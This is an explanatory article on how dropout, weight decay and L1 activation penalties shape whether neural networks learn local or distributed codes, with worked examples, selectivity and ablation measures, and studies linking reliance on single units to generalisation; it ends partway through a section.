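# Effects of dropout, weight decay and activation penalties on how distributed learned codes become

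## What does it mean for a learned code to be distributed, and how is it measured?

Dropout, weight decay and activation penalties are regularisers, which are constraints or disturbances that engineers add to a neural network's training, usually to improve its performance on data it has not seen. They also affect how the trained network stores information. A network that sorts photographs might end up with one internal unit that switches on for dogs, several interchangeable dog units, or only a pattern over hundreds of units that later layers can use to detect a dog. Researchers call the single dog unit a local code and the pattern over hundreds of units a distributed code. The difference matters for understanding a network by inspecting its units one at a time, and for predicting how much goes wrong when some units fail.

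### Units, activations and the three regularisers

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers, and those between input and output consist of hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation. A common choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which is exactly zero whenever the sum $z$ is negative. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, applies the same weights across the whole image to produce a map of activations, and "unit" then means one whole feature map.

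Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For classification, the loss is normally the cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

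Dropout interferes with the activations while this goes on. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, described a procedure that silences a fresh random selection of units for every training example. With a dropout rate of $q$, the layer above receives

$$\tilde{h}_j = r_j h_j, \qquad r_j = 0 \text{ with probability } q, \text{ otherwise } 1,$$

in place of the activation $h_j$. At test time every unit is present, and multiplying the outgoing weights by $1-q$ keeps the expected input to the next layer the same. (The paper's own symbol $p$ stands for the probability of keeping a unit, so $p = 1-q$, which is an easy way to misread it.) Dropping half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs often worked best.

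Weight decay acts on the weights. It adds a penalty on their squares to the loss, $\mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$, and a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then becomes

$$w_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w_i - \eta\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}.$$

Every weight shrinks by the same small fraction at each step, and only those that keep reducing the loss hold their size. (Optimisers that rescale the step for each weight separately, such as Adam, break the exact match between shrinking the weights and penalising their squares.)

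An L1 activation penalty leaves the weights alone and charges for activity. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, add it to the cross-entropy of a language model in the form

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{D}\sum_{l=1}^{D} \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| h^{l}[m,n] \right|,$$

which is the average absolute activation over $D$ layers, $M$ positions in the text and $N$ hidden units per layer, times a coefficient $\lambda$. With a mild coefficient, more than 99% of the hidden activations in their models were zero, at negligible cost in performance on downstream tasks.

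### Four properties that share a name

Psychologists and neuroscientists were arguing over local and distributed codes long before anyone examined the inside of a deep network. The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin introduced the term "grandmother cell" as a joke in a 1969 lecture at MIT. In his story, retold in *The Value of Failure in Science*, a surgeon removes the brain cells that hold a patient's memory of his mother and then moves on to grandmothers. The joke led to a serious dispute, in which Barlow and Bowers defended cells of this kind and Plaut, McClelland and Quian Quiroga opposed them, according to *An extension of the localist representation theory* by Roy (2013), who favors the localist side. The opposing theory of parallel distributed processing holds that networks spread each concept over many units that mean little individually. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where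 do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, complained that people held this view so strongly that few had looked at single units to check it. They examined single units in small artificial networks and varied the dropout rate, among other things.

Under the definition that *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* (Roy, 2017) presents as standard, a code is distributed if it takes a pattern over several units to represent a concept and each unit helps represent more than one concept. A local unit has a meaning that an observer can read off without looking at any other unit. Several units may share the same meaning and still be local.

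People use "distributed" to mean at least four things. The first is low activation sparsity, where sparsity is the share of units that are silent on a given input. The second is low selectivity, meaning that a unit responds to many classes or features instead of one. The third is redundancy, meaning that the same information can be read from more than one unit or group of units. The fourth is low reliance, meaning that performance drops little when particular units are removed. Redundancy does not guarantee low reliance, because reliance depends on how the rest of the network uses the information a layer holds. If no later layer reads a spare copy, that copy does not help when the original is removed.

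A small example shows that the four properties don't always occur together. Suppose eight units must distinguish four classes, A to D, and each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Here are three ways to do it.

| Class | One unit per class, four spare | Two copies per class | Mixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 0000 | 1100 0000 | 1010 1010 |
| B | 0100 0000 | 0011 0000 | 1001 0110 |
| C | 0010 0000 | 0000 1100 | 0110 0101 |
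| D | 0001 0000 | 0000 0011 | 0101 1001 |

In the mixed pattern, every unit is on for exactly two classes. For simplicity, suppose the next layer counts how many of each class's units are on and picks the class with the highest count. Ties count as errors. The scores are as follows (the selectivity index is defined below).

| Property | One unit per class, four spare | Two copies per class | Mixed pattern |
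|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | 7/8 | 6/8 | 4/8 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 for four units, 0 for the four spare ones | 1 for all eight | 0.5 for all eight |
| Redundancy | none | either of two units identifies the class | no single unit identifies the class, any of five pairs does |
| Reliance: accuracy after the worst single loss | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliance: average accuracy after four random losses | 50% | 79% | 67% |

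Two copies per class is a local code by any reasonable definition, since one glance at one unit settles whether its class is present. It also survives the loss of any one unit without a single error, exactly as the mixed pattern does, and under this readout it holds up better than the mixed pattern when half the layer goes. Robustness to the loss of a unit is therefore no evidence that a code is distributed. (Someone who knew that exactly one class is always present could recover A in the one-unit-per-class arrangement from the silence of the other three units. A readout that only counts active units cannot.)

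A distributed code also doesn't have to be robust. Two units can encode four classes as 00, 01, 10 and 11, but if either unit sticks at zero, half of the classes are mistaken for others and accuracy drops to 50%. Roy lists both efficiency and resilience among the characteristics of distributed codes. They are efficient because $n$ on-off units have $2^n$ patterns, while a local code can represent only $n$ concepts with the same units. But efficiency competes with resilience, because a code that uses every pattern has none left over to absorb errors.

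Activation sparsity is the easiest of the four to measure in a ReLU network, where one can count zeros. Most current language models use smoother functions such as SiLU or GELU. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these do not produce strict zeros, so a sparsity figure for such a model depends on the threshold the researcher chooses for "silent". An average can also hide dead units, which never respond to any input. In the arrangement with one unit per class, four of the seven silent units are dead, but the overall figure of 7/8 does not separate them from the units that respond to other classes. The figure also varies between inputs. Cetin and colleagues found that the positions in a text with the most active units often had orders of magnitude more of them than the average position.

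### Measuring selectivity

For selectivity, most of the experiments on regularisers use an index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. The researcher runs a test set through the network, averages a unit's activation over all the inputs of each class, and computes

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

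where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of the class averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over all the other classes. Take a unit with class averages of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0. The other three classes average 0.5, so the index is $2.5/3.5 \approx 0.71$. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to one class only scores 1. In the mixed pattern above, each unit has averages of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives $(1 - \frac{1}{3})/(1 + \frac{1}{3}) = 0.5$.

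For a dead unit, the formula divides zero by zero. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, add $10^{-7}$ to the denominator, so a dead unit scores 0, the same as a unit that responds equally to everything. This matters for any regulariser that kills units. Averaged over the layer, the one-unit-per-class arrangement and the mixed pattern both score 0.5, although the first is a strictly local code and the second is distributed.

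Morcos and colleagues note another weakness of the index: a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. Suppose a noiseless unit has an activation of 4 for class A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. Its activation identifies all four classes, which amounts to 2 bits of information when the classes are equally common, yet its index is only 0.33. A unit that fires only for A has the maximum index of 1 but carries about 0.8 bits, because its activation does not distinguish B, C and D. In the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues trained, batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and spread, lowered the index but raised the mutual information between units and classes. They therefore repeated their selectivity analyses with mutual information and found qualitatively similar results.

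The index can also be too generous, because it compares averages and ignores overlap. Gale, Martin and Bowers use a stricter test. They count a unit as a local code for class A only if its activations for A are disjoint from its activations for everything else, which for a unit that switches on for its class means

$$\min_{x \in A} h(x) > \max_{x \notin A} h(x).$$

They also accept units that switch off for their class, and they require a gap of at least 0.05. If a unit gives 4, 5 and 6 on the three inputs of its preferred class and 0 on 99 inputs from other classes, it passes the test and its index is 1. If one of those 99 inputs produces 4.5 instead, the index falls only to 0.98, but the unit fails the test because 4.5 is higher than the 4 it gives for an input of its preferred class.

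Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied both standards to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using the 721,536 training photographs that it classified correctly. Of the 2,239 units they sampled from one of its upper layers, 1,487 had an index above 0.9, but no unit in any of the three layers they examined passed the disjointness test. A softer version of that test measures the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than every image from outside the class. The highest share for any unit in the network was 8%, for a unit that favoured monarch butterflies. Another butterfly unit had an index of 0.92 although 72 of the 1,241 butterfly pictures did not activate it at all.

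Part of the discrepancy comes from the large number of other images. If 1% of the non-butterflies drive a unit strongly, that is about 7,200 pictures, nearly six times the number of butterflies, yet they barely change the average over all other images. Disjointness is also a severe standard with this many images, since a single odd or mislabelled photograph is enough to fail it. This doesn't fully explain the AlexNet result, because even the best units fell far below 100% on the softer test. But a count of zero local units over 700,000 photographs is not directly comparable to a count of twenty over the 500 artificial patterns that Gale, Martin and Bowers used in their basic setup.

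All of these tests examine one unit at a time, so their results depend on how the information lines up with the units. Suppose two features occupy two units, one each. If training had instead rotated both features by 45 degrees, each unit would respond to both and look polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated things), but a later layer could still separate the features perfectly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress this case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* because people often take polysemantic units as proof of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, even though rotation alone can produce them. This is why Morcos and colleagues speak of single directions, a term that covers both individual units and fixed linear combinations of them.

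### Measuring reliance by ablation

Researchers measure how much a network relies on a unit by ablating it, which means fixing its activation at a constant, usually zero, and seeing how far performance falls. Morcos and colleagues compared two constants in convolutional networks, zero and the unit's average activation, and found that using the average reduced performance more.

Cumulative ablation extends this to many units. The experimenter removes units one after another in random order, records the accuracy at each step, and repeats the process with other orders. The curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance, and a steeper fall means that the network relies more heavily on single directions. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. In the eight-unit example, the average accuracy after removing one, two and four units is 87.5%, 75% and 50% with one unit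 per class, 100%, 96% and 79% with two copies per class, and 100%, 96% and 67% with the mixed pattern. The last two codes have the same accuracy after one and two removals because, in each of them, exactly 4 of the 28 possible pairs of units make the network fail on a class when removed.

Ablating units tests only directions along the unit axes, so Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all units at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation. The results of ablation also depend on the order in which units are removed. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. The first five removals cut accuracy on that class by about 28%, while random removals had almost no effect. Accuracy can therefore stay flat under random removal even when one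 class depends heavily on a few units.

The choice of performance measure can hide damage in the same way. Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts scenes into 365 categories, and overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. With so many categories, a loss of 23 points on one of them lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 points, so the bed unit would seem unimportant in an experiment that reported only overall accuracy.

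Duplication is a more serious problem for single-unit ablation. Leavitt and Morcos explain that if several units carry the same critical property, removing any one of them shows little effect, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the property does not matter. In the two-copy arrangement, all eight ablations have zero effect, as do ablations of the four dead units in the one-unit-per-class arrangement, so the test cannot distinguish a duplicated unit from one that does nothing.

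Removing units jointly separates the two cases. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that, in transformers trained to sort, ablating components of one group individually changed accuracy by 3.1% on average, while ablating the group together reduced it by 43.8%. Redundancy explains only part of this fourteenfold ratio, which the paper emphasizes, because removing several components would reduce accuracy more than removing one even if none of them duplicated another.

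Another remedy is to ablate a direction instead of a unit. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 in the layer's activation space, replacing the activation vector $h$ by $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$ removes whatever the units jointly encode along it. In the two-copy code, taking $v$ halfway between the axes of units 1 and 2 removes both copies of A in one step. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) shows how much the results of the two methods can differ in a language model. Ablating a unit that distinguished function words ("the", "of") from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible log-loss. Projecting out the direction for the same distinction harmed the model's predictions 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction of equal size. The comparison with a random direction makes this result persuasive, since removing a direction affects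 every unit in the layer and might have done harm whatever the direction represented.

Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit present. However many units or directions the experimenter removes, ablation can show what the trained network depends on, but not whether a network could have learned the task equally well with a different code. Testing that requires changing the training.

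## What does each regulariser reward in a network small enough to work out by hand?

A regulariser changes how a network stores information by giving some arrangements a lower training loss than others. The smallest network that shows this has an input that is always 1, a layer of $n$ identical ReLU units, and an output that must equal 1. Each unit contributes $1/n$ to the output. This contribution is the unit's activation $h_j$ times its outgoing weight $v_j$. With $n=1$ a single unit produces the whole output, and with $n=4$ each of four units produces a quarter of it. Both versions have zero error, so any difference in their training loss comes from the regulariser.

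| Regulariser | Cost | $n=1$ | $n=4$ | Cheaper arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout at rate $q$ (numbers for $q=0.5$) | $\frac{q}{(1-q)n}$ | 1 | 0.25 | spread out |
| Weight decay, outgoing weights only | $1/n$ | 1 | 0.25 | spread out |
| Weight decay, both layers | 2 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| L1 activation penalty, outgoing weight vector of length 1 | $\sqrt{n}$ | 1 | 2 | concentrated |

The last three rows leave out the coefficient $\lambda$ that sets the strength of the penalty.

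### Dropout

The theoretical papers use a version of dropout that multiplies the surviving activations by $1/(1-q)$ during training and leaves the weights unchanged at test time. At $q=0.5$, this doubles the surviving activations. With one unit, the output is 2 half of the time and 0 the other half. Both differ from the target of 1 by 1, so the expected squared error is 1. With four units, there are 16 equally likely patterns of survival. The squared error is 1 in the two patterns where all or none survive, 0.25 in the eight where one or three survive, and 0 in the six where two survive. The average is 0.25.

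In general, if the contributions $c_j = v_j h_j$ add up to 1, the output under dropout is still 1 on average, and the expected squared error is its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j \frac{r_j}{1-q}\,c_j - 1\Big)^2\Big] = \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j c_j^2 .$$

When $n$ units contribute equally, the penalty is $q/((1-q)n)$. It is larger when contributions are unequal. At $q=0.5$, the penalty is 0.52 for four units that supply 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, about twice the 0.25 for four equal ones.

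The formula carries over to larger networks with one hidden layer and squared error. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, showed that dropout on a layer of ReLU units adds exactly

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j \|v_j\|^2\, \overline{h_j^2}$$

to the loss, where $\|v_j\|$ is the length of the unit's outgoing weight vector and $\overline{h_j^2}$ is its average squared activation over the training inputs. They argue that this pushes all units toward nearly equal contributions, and in small digit classifiers they found that contributions did become more equal at higher dropout rates.

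The units in the four-unit network contribute equally, but they are copies of each other, so dropout rewards redundancy there. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) fully solves the case of a linear hidden layer, and its solution also covers networks with more than one output. Suppose two linear units must pass on two independent features, one at strength 1 and the other at strength 0.2, with $q=0.5$. The paper's theorem gives an optimal network that passes on the first feature at strength 2/3, half from each unit, and drops the second. Without dropout, the two units could carry both features perfectly.

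Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, also connect dropout to redundancy, by treating it as noise on a communication channel. If each of $N$ layers loses a fraction $q$ of its units, a code with no redundancy keeps about $(1-q)^N$ of its capacity, while an error-correcting code can keep $1-q$. They conclude that noise discourages codes with one unit per feature. This is consistent with the four-unit example when each feature has just one unit. However, giving a feature several dedicated units also adds redundancy, and the dropout formula does not make this worse than a mixed pattern with the same contributions.

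### Weight decay

Suppose first that weight decay acts only on the outgoing weights and every unit has an activation of 1. Each outgoing weight is then $1/n$, and the sum of squares is $n \times 1/n^2 = 1/n$. Because the weights are squared, the penalty is larger for one large weight than for several small ones with the same total, so weight decay rewards spreading the weight across units, as dropout does.

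Weight decay usually acts on both layers, though, and then the advantage of spreading disappears. Let $w$ be the weight into a unit. The input is 1, so the unit's activation is $w$ and its contribution is $wv$. For any required product,

$$w^2 + v^2 = (|w|-|v|)^2 + 2|wv| \ \ge\ 2|wv| ,$$

and the cost reaches its minimum of $2|wv|$ when the two weights have the same size. Four units with $w=1$ and $v=1/4$ cost 4.25, but changing both weights to $1/2$ leaves the output alone and brings the cost down to 2. One unit with $w=v=1$ also costs 2. So do the unequal contributions of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, because the total is always twice the sum of the contributions. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, found the same freedom in a two-layer ReLU network with many inputs: at the optimum, any part of one unit's contribution can move to another unit without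 changing either the output or the penalty.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, proved a general version of this result for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. Let $u_j$ be the vector of weights into unit $j$. The proof takes three steps:

1. Multiplying $u_j$ by a positive number $a$ multiplies the ReLU's output by $a$, so dividing $v_j$ by $a$ leaves the network's function unchanged.
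2. Among all these rescalings, the cheapest has $\|u_j\| = |v_j|$, and at that point $\frac12(\|u_j\|^2 + v_j^2)$ equals $\|u_j\|\,|v_j|$.
3. This product does not depend on the scaling either, so one can rescale again until $\|u_j\| \le 1$ and let the outgoing weight carry the size.

Training with weight decay therefore has the same best functions as the problem

$$\min\ \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_j |v_j| \quad \text{subject to } \|u_j\| \le 1 ,$$

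which is an L1 penalty over units. With several outputs, $|v_j|$ becomes the length of the unit's outgoing weight vector, a form that statisticians call the group lasso. *Weighted variation spaces* uses another name for the same kind of sum: *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023) describes weight decay as equivalent to penalising the network's path-norm.

A squared penalty barely pushes on a weight that is already small, because the slope of $v^2$ shrinks with $v$. The slope of $|v|$ stays at 1 until the weight is exactly zero, so an L1 penalty switches off a unit that reduces the loss by less than it adds to the penalty. This effect appears in the one-output example when the total output $s$ can fall short of 1. With two-layer weight decay the criterion is $(s-1)^2 + \lambda s$, so the best output is $1-\lambda/2$, and every weight is zero once $\lambda$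 reaches 2. With dropout the best output is $n/(n + \frac{q}{1-q})$, which falls as $q$ rises but stays positive for any rate below 1. Helmbold and Long proved that two-layer weight decay has a threshold of this kind, and that it is higher when the inputs are larger.

The weight decay penalty is the same for any number of interchangeable units, so it does not by itself determine whether a code becomes concentrated. The task can determine this, as a network with two inputs shows. If the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ must both produce an output of 1, a single unit that responds to both has a penalty of $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, while two units that each respond to one input have a total penalty of 4. Weight decay therefore rewards the shared, unselective unit. If the second input must produce $-1$ instead, no single ReLU unit can do the task, because its contribution always has the sign of its outgoing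 weight. The solution with the lowest penalty then uses specialised units and has a penalty of 4, so weight decay rewards selective units in this task.

Neyshabur and colleagues also note that a sufficiently wide network always has an optimum with at most one more active unit than there are training examples. This limits how many units the network needs, but because of the ties, solutions with many more active units can have the same penalty. Which of these solutions training reaches may depend on the starting weights, so it has to be determined from the experiments on weight decay.

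### L1 activation penalties

Now let the penalty be the sum of the activations, and let the outgoing weights form a vector of length 1. A single unit has an outgoing weight of 1 and an activation of 1, so the penalty is 1. With four equal units, each outgoing weight must be $1/2$ for the squares to add up to 1, and each activation must be $1/2$ to contribute a quarter of the output. The penalty is then 2. For $n$ equal units it is $\sqrt n$, so this penalty favours concentrating the code in one unit. Geometrically, the activation vector has length 1 in every case, and among vectors of a given length, the sum of absolute values is smallest when the vector lies along one axis.

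Without the limit on the weights, halving every activation and doubling every outgoing weight would leave the output unchanged and halve the penalty. Repeating this would drive the penalty toward zero for any number of units. Neyshabur and colleagues used the same rescaling in their proof, but weight decay penalises the larger outgoing weights and an L1 activation penalty does not. The type of limit also matters. If each outgoing weight can be as large as 1 independently of the others, four units with weights of 1 and activations of $1/4$ have a total penalty of 1, the same as one unit. So the penalty favours a single unit here only because the units share one limit on their combined outgoing weight.

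Weight decay on both layers can supply that budget. With $n$ equal units, the penalty is smallest when each has $w = v = 1/\sqrt n$, so the activations add up to $\sqrt n$, as they did with the fixed length. This minimum penalty is the same for one unit as for four, so adding a small L1 term favours one unit, while adding a small amount of dropout favours four. Whether weight decay goes with a concentrated or a spread-out code can therefore depend on the rest of the training setup.

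### Which penalties depend on the choice of axes

A linear layer can be rotated freely, as long as the outgoing weights turn with it, because the two rotations cancel in the output. Take two linear units, without a ReLU, that must turn the input $(1,0)$ into $(3,0)$ and leave the input $(0,1)$ as it is. One solution gives each input its own unit, with incoming and outgoing weights of $\sqrt3$ for the first and 1 for the second. Another solution turns this layer by 45 degrees, so that both units respond to both inputs. The outputs are identical, but the regularisers don't all treat the two solutions alike (activation and dropout costs are sums over the two inputs, with $q = 0.5$):

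| Cost | One input per unit | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weights, both layers | 8 | 8 |
| Squared activations | 4 | 4 |
| Dropout | 10 | 8 |
| L1 activation penalty | 2.73 | 3.86 |

Rotation preserves the length of a vector, so it cannot change the sum of its squared entries. Dropout and L1 penalties act on units one at a time, so they depend on how the code lines up with the unit axes. In the first solution the two units contribute 3 and 1, giving a dropout penalty of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. After the rotation both contribute 2, and the dropout penalty falls to $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. But the L1 penalty rises by a factor of $\sqrt2$, because each input now activates two units instead of one.

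Mianjy and colleagues proved that in every linear network with one hidden layer, all units contribute equally at any optimum under dropout. To reach equal contributions, training may have to mix features within a unit, which makes the unit polysemantic. But dropout rewards mixing only when it makes the contributions more equal. If both inputs had to come out at strength 3, the one-input-per-unit solution would already have equal contributions, and the dropout penalty would be 18 both before and after the rotation.

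With a ReLU, the layer can no longer be rotated freely. In the rotated network, the input $(0,1)$ produces activations of about 0.71 in one unit and $-0.71$ in the other. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the output is roughly $(0.5, 0.5)$ instead of $(0,1)$. The rotation still leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, but it now causes errors, so even training with weight decay alone favours some directions over others. This is how squared penalties on the weights can select individual units in a ReLU network, as the L1 equivalence implies.

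### Dropout as an adaptive squared penalty

The dropout formula resembles weight decay with a separate coefficient for each weight. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked this out for models with no hidden layer, in which dropout silences input features. For linear regression with half the squared error as the loss, the added cost is exactly

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i \sum_j x_{ij}^2\, \beta_j^2 ,$$

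where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in example $i$ and $\beta_j$ is its weight. A feature costs nothing on examples where it is absent. If one feature has the value 1 in 4 of 100 examples and another has it in all 100, the same weight is 25 times cheaper on the rare feature.

For logistic regression, where the model outputs a probability $p_i$ for one of two classes, Wager and colleagues expanded the cost to second order and got the same sum with an extra factor:

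$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i \sum_j p_i(1-p_i)\, x_{ij}^2\, \beta_j^2 .$$

The factor is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and 0.0099 for a prediction of 99%, so dropout penalises large weights less where the model is confident. This makes it better suited than ordinary weight decay to features that are rare but informative. In a simulation with 50 such features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active, dropout reached 73% accuracy on the test examples that contained a useful feature and weight decay reached 66%. Over all test examples, the accuracies were 55% and 53%. The penalty on a rare feature's weight is only reduced if the feature occurs together with others that help make the prediction confident. The second-order formula is also approximate, and tends to overstate the penalty for predictions near 50% and understate it for very confident ones.

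This matters for selectivity because the output layer uses the hidden units as its features. In the formula of Arora and colleagues, a unit that fires on 1% of inputs adds a hundredth of the penalty of one that makes the same contribution on every input. The formula does not reward a unit for responding to more classes. If a layer has room for four dedicated units per class, each class already gets the 0.25 of the four-unit example while every unit responds to only one class. If the layer is too small for that, spreading a class over more units means sharing them with other classes, and the next layer then needs extra weights to cancel the overlap. Dropout could therefore lower or preserve selectivity, depending on how many units the layer has for the task.

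### Where the small cases stop predicting deep networks

All of these calculations treat dropout as a positive penalty added to the ordinary loss. Helmbold and Long showed that this can fail when dropout is applied to the inputs of a ReLU layer as well as to the layer itself. In their example, two inputs feed two hidden ReLU units, which feed one output. Every weight is 1, and $q=0.5$. For the input $(1,-1)$, both hidden units are inactive and the output is 0. If dropout removes the second input, the hidden units become active and the output can reach 8. When the correct output is 8, the squared error is 64 without dropout but averages 54 with it, so the dropout penalty is $-10$. When the correct output is 0, the penalty is $+6$. Because its sign depends on the label, the dropout penalty can't be treated as a penalty on the code itself.

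Depth also changes the amounts. In a stack of $L$ hidden layers, each with $n$ identical units and dropout, the expected squared error of the one-output example becomes

$$\Big(1 + \frac{q}{(1-q)n}\Big)^{L} - 1 .$$

For three layers at $q=0.5$, this is 7 with one unit per layer and about 0.95 with four. The errors compound across layers, so spreading reduces it much more than in one layer. Helmbold and Long used a similar product to construct networks in which the dropout penalty and the size of the required output both grow exponentially with depth, while the weight-decay penalty grows roughly linearly.

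Dropout can favour negative weights even on a task that seems to need only positive ones: output 1 when all inputs are 1, and output 0 when all inputs are 0. With more than 18 inputs and wide enough layers, every optimum under dropout uses at least one negative weight. The proof constructs a network with blocks of hidden units, in which unit $i$ is active only if dropout keeps input $i$ and removes all the inputs before it. When the inputs are all 1, exactly one unit in each block is active unless dropout removes every input, and this protects the later layers from most of the input noise. This network is not necessarily the optimum, but it beats any network with only non-negative weights. Without dropout, as at test time, only the first unit in each block is active. Most units in that layer would therefore look dead on this task, even though they were active during training when dropout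 removed earlier inputs.

Helmbold and Long read the negative weights as a form of co-adaptation, the mutual dependence between units that dropout's inventors hoped to break. Arora and colleagues disagreed, arguing that dropout does prevent co-adaptation. The two results are compatible because the groups use the word differently. Arora and colleagues call units co-adapted when a few of them dominate the output, which dropout on a single hidden layer does penalise. Helmbold and Long mean weights that compensate for one another's noise. Units can contribute equally to the output and still depend closely on each other, so equal contributions alone are a poor guide to how independent they are.

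The hand calculations cover only dropout's effect on the expected loss. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated this from a second effect, which comes from the randomness of individual training steps. The exact formulas also assume squared error, while classifiers normally train on cross-entropy. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the linear results to deep linear networks, but leaves nonlinear units and the usual classification losses as open questions.

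The calculation for weight decay extends somewhat better to deeper networks. According to *PathProx* (2022), weight decay in deeper networks of ReLU-type units still penalises the product of the lengths of each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors. However, the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, so the penalty on a unit depends on the units in the layers above and below. The argument also relies on the ReLU's exact scaling, in which doubling a unit's input doubles its output. The smoother SiLU and GELU functions used in most current language models don't have this property, so for them weight decay is at best approximately equivalent to an L1 penalty over units.

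## Do networks that rely on few units generalise worse?

In the hand-worked examples, one arrangement of units was better than another only because its regularisation penalty was smaller. Engineers care more about generalisation, meaning how well a network does on data it has not seen. Morcos and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks that depend heavily on single directions tend to generalise worse. They also suggested that units selective for one class may be unnecessary or even harmful. Their evidence for the first claim is strong within the narrow range of networks they tried, but their evidence against selective units is much more indirect.

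### Networks that memorise

The argument starts from memorisation. A network that has found the pattern behind the labels only has to store the pattern, but a network that memorises has to store an answer for each example. This takes up more of its capacity and so, Morcos and colleagues reasoned, more directions in activation space. Disturbing a random direction is then more likely to damage something the network needs. (They assume that the memorising network fills a sizeable share of its capacity. A very wide network could memorise a small dataset with few of its units, and most random disturbances would miss them.)

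They tested this on three kinds of ReLU network:

- a perceptron (a fully connected network) with two hidden layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST
- an 11-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes
- ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet

For each kind of network, they shuffled the labels of some fraction of the training images. Shuffling kept the number of images per class the same but broke the link between image and label, so a network could only get those images right by memorising them. They then removed units cumulatively in random orders, from all layers of the perceptron and from the last three layers of the convolutional networks. They tracked accuracy on the training data, because no network can generalise from random labels. All the networks started near 100%. In all three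 settings, those trained with shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than those trained without, though a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster loss.

The networks trained on shuffled labels were also clearly more sensitive when Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all units of the perceptron and the CIFAR-10 network. So their fragility is not confined to individual units.

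A steep ablation curve points to many units that the network can't work without, rather than just a few, which is also what the argument about memorisation predicts. A network that depends on only one or two units can have a fairly gentle curve. Suppose a network has 100 units and fails if it loses any vital one. If we remove ten units at random, the network still works 90% of the time if it has one vital unit, but only about a third of the time if it has ten.

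### Networks trained on correct labels

A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them, so the result might not carry over to ordinary training. To check, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on unmodified CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in their starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate, which the researchers varied to get a spread in generalisation. The five networks that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks with a smaller area under the ablation curve tended to have a larger generalisation error. The networks formed separate clusters, but the same relationship also appeared within clusters, so differences between clusters do not fully explain it.

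The area also tracked overfitting during training. In an MNIST perceptron, it began to shrink at the point where the training loss and the test loss started to diverge. Over the course of training, the area and the test loss had a rank correlation of −0.728. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.)

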